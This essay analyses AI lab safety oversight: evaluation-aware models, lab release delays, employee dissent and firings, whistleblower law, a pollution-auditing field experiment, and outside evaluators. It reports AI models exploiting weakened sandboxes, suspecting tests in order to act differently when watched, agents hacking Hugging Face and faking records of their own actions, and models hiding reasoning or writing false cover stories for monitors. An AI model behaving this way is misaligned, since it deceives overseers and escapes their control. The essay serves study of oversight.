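Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In one set of tests, staff weakened the sandbox to see whether the model would take advantage. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Taken alone, that is an impressive improvement.

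But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had also noticed that the model mentioned this possibility more often than other recent Claude models did, and said that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

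If a model suspects it is being tested, its score could greatly understate how often it would misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 31 of 1,000 test runs and suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion has no effect, it will misbehave about 3.1% of the time in real use as well. If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all 31 cases come from the other 40 runs, a rate of 78%, yet its overall test score is the same. Testers could compare the two kinds of run, but 40 runs is a small sample, and whatever made those runs seem real might also have affected the model's behaviour.

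The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. If the model also nearly always suspects a test in ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests may carry over. The danger is greatest when a model can tell tests from ordinary use.

METR partly avoided this problem with Opus 4.6 by looking at what had happened since launch. It said it was confident that the risk of sabotage was very low partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is valuable, but a lab doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

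### Models and training that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has also accepted delays that its policy doesn't seem to have required. In 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, part of the Mythos class, from general access and didn't release a model of that class until June. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) places this between the weakening of the company's safety pledge and its preparations to sell shares to the public. Anthropic gave up sales when it had a strong reason to impress investors, which counts against the idea that the February rewrite was just an excuse to release everything sooner. The government forced the company to withdraw its leading models soon after the June release, but that doesn't show how cautious the company itself is.

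On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to announce a further delay. The company would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

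The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is unsurprising, because rivals can keep going and Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. The estimate supports the company's argument that one developer can't slow the field much. But it doesn't include the cost to Anthropic, and six weeks could be very expensive for a company whose models compete with new releases almost every month.

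Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic didn't announce that a model had crossed a threshold. The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up time for safety, but not that the thresholds would make them do so. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. Its leaders have similar freedom to decide when to start again.

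## What happens to lab employees who object

Amodei could delay Anthropic's next training run because he runs the company. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can only argue, take the concern to someone with more power, tell outsiders or quit. People at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all of these since 2024. Their cases help test motivated blindness as an explanation, because someone who resigns over a danger has noticed it.

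### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By August, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to a later Fortune article. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He suspected others had left for similar reasons but couldn't speak for all of them.

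Employees who left weren't necessarily free to talk. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then dropped it and released former employees from the promise.

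In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing contract clauses that bar people from criticizing them over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

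### A petition that executives signed too

Two years later, far more people were willing to sign the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

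Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the petition, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. An OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with some of the company's most senior people, so the 394 signatures are weak evidence of dissent. They are better evidence that warning signs were not lost on the signers, who agreed that there is a "real risk" of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down.

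OpenAI staff had disagreed with their leaders more openly a few months before. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on election campaigns. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs about OpenAI's links to the group at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on internal Slack messages.

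*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave. The seven were still at OpenAI when the story came out in July.

So staff can sometimes change what their company does. But a lab gives up far less by making a public statement about a super PAC than by delaying a model, so this success is weak evidence that the same employees could stop a launch.

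### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon's posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear a technology keep building it, and gave a different answer for each company. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they have to get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. His description of OpenAI resembles motivated blindness, although people can fail to take a danger seriously without having a motive to ignore it. He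 describes people at Anthropic as taking a calculated risk. This is only one person's impression, but few people have worked at both companies and been willing to compare them in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that "Jacob is correct here" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Sam Marks, another researcher, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He thought that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals (Fortune, 2026).

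If Marks is right, the people closest to the decisions have noticed the general danger, but they might still miss a specific warning sign. Coxon's posts mention the Hugging Face attack, which everyone knew about by then, but no test result that Anthropic had misread or ignored. Someone can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone by 2030 and still find an innocent explanation for an odd score on their own model.

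Hubinger doesn't seem to have lost his job for agreeing with Coxon. His chief executive, Amodei, held similar views, which probably helped. After Hubinger's statement, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). An Anthropic employee who thought the company was exaggerating the risks might have found it harder to speak up.

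### Three firings and two explanations

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The following week, the three published their account in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | What the researchers say happened |
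| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach | Tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation |
| Balesni | Working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable | Checked with managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases | Accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that IT had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes |

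OpenAI said that an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes both statements and notes that the company was no more specific. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him his firing was about the way he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

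The two sides disagree mostly about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they followed the company's working norms, which then changed without warning. Both could be right if the written policy was strict and people had routinely ignored it. In that case the three broke a rule that others also broke, and the important question is why OpenAI enforced it against these three.

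Wang's case is hard to reconcile with the first news reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that all three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to the letter, Wang's case involves only an internal email. Either the first reports were too general or the letter leaves something out.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), written before the researchers had spoken, pointed out that nobody had reported what was allegedly leaked, who received it or who at OpenAI made the decision. The letter settles little of this. Its writers deny leaking to The Information a story about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

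OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, since a lab has to protect details of its models and security and can't prove that information was sensitive by publishing it. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the stated reason for a dismissal is real or an excuse. Korbak had written in September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", which gives a possible motive for retaliation but doesn't show that OpenAI retaliated. It would help to know whether colleagues who handled information the same way, but hadn't criticized the company, kept their jobs.

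In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reports. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that he was fired partly because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns had nothing to do with the firing. Two such disputes in three years make it more plausible that OpenAI has a problem with critics, but also that its safety staff often share more with outsiders than the company allows.

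Even if OpenAI's firings were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking up, because colleagues can't see the evidence any better than outsiders can. Suppose five people notice the same danger and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the firings cut each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%. The real drop could be larger, since people often decide whether to speak by watching whether anyone else does.

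The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The request seems sensible whoever is right about the firings, because clear rules would protect employees who follow them and give OpenAI a much stronger case against anyone who breaks them.

### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, doubts had spread well beyond a few named critics. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some thought training should stop altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

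These doubts are more specific than Coxon's. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These staff had evidently noticed the warning signs.

"Many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or 50%. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Mills also reports that some insiders think the problems can be fixed.

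Both companies replied that they take the risk seriously. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Six days later, Amodei paused general release of Anthropic's new frontier models. Perhaps staff pressure contributed, but the company may already have been planning the pause when Mills's article appeared.

In the cases of 2026, Coxon, Hubinger and Mills's sources all saw danger. So did the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. But they lacked the power to make anyone act. Judging by these cases, fear of speaking up and lack of authority are probably bigger obstacles for many warnings than motivated blindness.

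This conclusion has a weakness, because people who fail to notice a warning don't resign over it or call a reporter. A list of objectors can show that some staff see the danger, but not how many colleagues looked at the same results and missed it. Decision-makers may also be more likely to miss warnings. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, although the executives might say that they know about the risks and weigh them differently.

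### Who gains from alarm?

Some people also have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Huamani notes that skeptics suspect AI companies of warning about their technology partly to make it seem all-powerful. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* observed that within one fortnight both companies had published such warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Warnings may also give companies a bigger role in writing the rules. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asks what the companies' leaders have to gain and describes them as seeking to shape how AI is controlled.

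Safety researchers have interests of their own. If a lab becomes more worried about its models, their teams can expect more money, computers and influence. They may also have taken the job because they were already worried, and the work may push them further towards alarm, much as arguing one side swayed Spamann's law students. Those who leave may gain a large audience. Coxon gained one overnight, and within a month he was listed as a witness for a New York City Council hearing.

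Executives who discount some alarms are therefore not necessarily biased. But raising an alarm is most rewarding when the alarm is general. A company can say that AI might destroy humanity without losing customers, whereas saying that its own next model isn't safe enough to sell will cost it money. Employees also gain much less from giving their manager an unwelcome report than from a warning that matches company policy. The most credible warnings are specific and require some sacrifice from the person making them. Kokotajlo expected to lose a fortune by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. The emails about monitoring were specific, and they probably did nothing for the careers of the people who sent them.

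### Why people keep quiet

Silence is common in ordinary workplaces too. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Of these, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Many also worried about damaging a relationship or thought speaking up would do no good.

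The sample was small, and most of the concerns had nothing to do with safety. But the reasons for staying silent are interesting because few of them require a threat. A lab could strictly forbid retaliation and still not hear about a strange test result, because the engineer who saw it doesn't want to seem difficult just before a launch. Giving someone the formal job of arguing against the launch may help, since people expect that person to object.

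Employees are nevertheless an important source of information about wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the company did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of US financial markets, 7%.

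Of these employees, 82% of those whose names became public said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That figure is based on a small number of people's own accounts. The study would not have included employees who resolved a problem quietly inside the company, so the figure probably overstates the average risk of speaking up.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

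Fraud is also easier to report than an unclear danger. An accountant who finds invented sales knows that somebody has broken the law, but an AI researcher may only suspect that a model is hiding something. There may also be no rule against releasing the model, and so no fine from which a whistleblower could receive a share.

### Do internal reporting systems help?

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reporting, the step before external whistleblowing, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through hotlines and websites run by one large provider. Companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In a 2018 summary of the research, a fairly large increase in use (one standard deviation) was associated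 with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

The findings suggest that problems exist everywhere and that companies do better when they hear about them early, so a long list of complaints is not necessarily a sign of trouble. But this was not an experiment, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. If so, installing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. At Boeing, almost everyone knew how to report undue pressure, but many still feared the consequences.

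The number of internal safety reports at an AI lab could be informative, as long as outsiders don't treat a high number as a scandal. A lab with thousands of employees and no reports would be more worrying than one with fifty reports. But a report only helps if somebody with power acts on it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first US state law written for frontier AI companies. It forbids them from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on any investigation to the employee who made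 the report.

Under the law, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would make it harder for the company to win a case with a vague claim about broken trust.

The biggest weakness of California's AI law is that its new whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Contractors are among those left out. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May may not have qualified either, if its members were responsible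 for training and not for safety.

An older California law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a manager. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the older law may protect an ordinary engineer who reports that a lab has ignored its framework. It probably doesn't protect one who complains only that the framework is too weak.

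| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Directive in force through national laws; start date for AI Act breaches 2 August 2026 | Bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
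| What they can report | Specific catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Breaches of federal law, security flaws and failures to deal with serious dangers |
| Where they can report it | State attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company | Inside the company or to the authorities; to the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, or inside the company |

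The EU's whistleblower directive covers many more kinds of worker, but it mainly protects people who report that a company has broken a rule. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a frightening result in an internal test may not count as a breach. It is also doubtful how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco whose American employer fires them.

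The federal bill would fill several of these gaps, since it covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. It has sponsors from both parties but doesn't appear to have passed, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress acts on it. Twenty House Democrats also appealed to OpenAI directly in October, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

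None of these laws clearly covers what Korbak and Balesni say they were doing. METR is a non-profit, not a government body, and the laws don't list it or other AI companies as protected recipients. The two researchers describe their contacts as a normal part of their jobs, not as whistleblowing. Much of the most useful exchange between a lab and outside experts probably happens in the course of ordinary work, and it depends almost entirely on what the lab permits.

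New York City is considering a financial reward as well. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fine that results from their report. The healthcare figures from Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggest that this could bring more people forward. It would also give employees a reason to raise alarms, but they would gain little by exaggerating, because the reward would be paid only if the authorities found a violation and collected a fine. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing.

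## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and AI evaluators

A lab can't fire an outside evaluator for raising an alarm, but it can decline to invite that evaluator back. Companies have the same power over the financial auditors they hire, and in laboratory studies even an imaginary client swayed professional auditors. Unlike those studies, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a better arrangement would produce more honest reports in real work. The two-year field experiment involved pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

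### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to it and the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to audit.

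But auditors had a reason to be lenient, because a factory could choose one known for passing clients. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost.

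### The reform

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories, most of them in textiles, in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

Each factory in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

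With a 20% re-check rate, an auditor who repeatedly invents readings will probably have at least one of those visits re-checked. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that none of them is re-checked is about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

The researchers also needed true readings from factories under the old system to compare it with the new one. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of those factories without warning the auditors or telling the regulator what they found. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 factories across both groups.

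### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for dust from a factory boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories emitted between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% were in that range when re-checked. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, compared with 59% in the re-checks.

The auditors were probably choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention, because their readings bunched just below the limit and the re-checks did not. If factories had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most factories could already meet, the re-checks would have bunched there too. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

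| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |

The last two rows combine the study's regression estimates, so they are approximate. Under the old system, auditors passed 28.8 percentage points more readings than the re-checks did. The reform cut this gap by 81%, to 5.4 points. If auditors never failed a clean reading, a pass was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

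In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported fewer passes at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

### Less pollution, mostly from the worst factories

Factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, almost entirely because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

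The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system contributed a lot to the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a record of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

We can't tell from the random assignment which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the parts together. There were too few factories to test each part separately.

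Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the first year, before the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect. Their reported readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it was introduced. The bonus probably helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that re-checks also mattered. Under the old system, where auditors hadn't expected re-checks, audit firms that had recently been re-checked became more accurate.

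Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. With re-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency as long as factories could choose whom to hire.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the improvement might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

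Many of the auditors probably knew their numbers were false, so the experiment is strong evidence about how to reduce dishonest reporting but weaker evidence about motivated blindness. Random assignment and central payment should help with both, since they remove the reason to please the client. Re-checks might help less with an honest but biased evaluator, who doesn't expect a re-check to find anything wrong.

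### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside testing of AI models usually begins with an invitation from the developer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the best-documented outside inquiry so far, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine its agents' behaviour after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The resulting analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

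Wijk and colleagues are open about their terms with OpenAI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but the company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in all. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

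OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence the evaluators saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The extra visits improved the work a lot. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received almost 1,200, chosen by a simpler and broader search. They then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. They also learned on the third visit that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent. Until then they had assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

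The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The investigators had to trust much of its analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make the deception clear. The investigators never caught the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

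Some of the evidence may also have been unreliable before anyone analysed it. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked a record of its own actions. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

These are serious limitations, though it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for all of them. Nobody could have covered so much evidence in six days without AI help. A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack, but OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

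### An evaluator without a fee can still have a stake

Wijk and colleagues also explain how their relationship with OpenAI could have influenced them. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a future incident. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but stand by their conclusions.

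The Gujarat auditors wanted to keep clients who paid them, while METR wants to keep its access to models it can't study anywhere else. Refusing a fee is a sensible protection, but it doesn't remove that conflict of interest. An evaluator may also find it easier to act on a wish to encourage future openness than on a wish for money, because the first is partly public-spirited.

Still, METR shows no sign of behaving like the Gujarat auditors. Its joint report with Redwood disclosed that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The report raised fears about AI systems building their successors and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry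 it won't be enough* (2026). METR probably wouldn't have published either report if it cared only about pleasing labs.

### Has OpenAI provided "employee-like access"?

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month the company published principles for outside assessors, one of which is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, particularly if it lasts until after a launch.

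On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares the pilot's terms with those of the earlier inquiry and the Gujarat reform.

| | Gujarat reform | METR and Redwood inquiry | Transluce pilot |
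| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Researchers, at random | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | A central pool | No fee; OpenAI gave free use of its models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who re-checks the evaluator's work | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | No second team in the published terms | No second team in the published terms |
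| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None | None |
| Who controls disclosure | Auditors report to the regulator | OpenAI could remove non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The rule about internal-only models is especially limiting because it would prevent Transluce from publishing results about a model like the unreleased one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Transluce would still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

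Access to employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. This might well deter someone who wants to describe a mistake by management.

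The lack of Slack access matters because test results may not show what worried staff at the time. An evaluator who saw only the scores for the over-agreeable 2025 ChatGPT update could easily have missed the doubts that staff reportedly discussed on Slack.

The pilots improve on the July inquiry in some ways. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the inquiry. METR can set its own priorities while studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't have a finding removed merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally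 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce was due to begin its six weeks in early December and plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right, although it is too early to say OpenAI has abandoned the pledge.

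### Could the Gujarat reform work for AI?

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its own inquiry at OpenAI fell short of what it had proposed. The investigators couldn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

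Another approach is to assess companies at regular intervals, without waiting for a public launch. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated in this way. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. Regular assessments should reduce deadline pressure and help evaluators find problems with models that a company uses only internally. But the developers still had to approve the release of any non-public information.

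A system closer to Gujarat's would have an outside body collect money from every developer, assign the evaluators and pay them a fixed fee. Developers could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. This is probably the most useful part of the reform to copy, but AI differs from pollution in ways that would make copying it harder.

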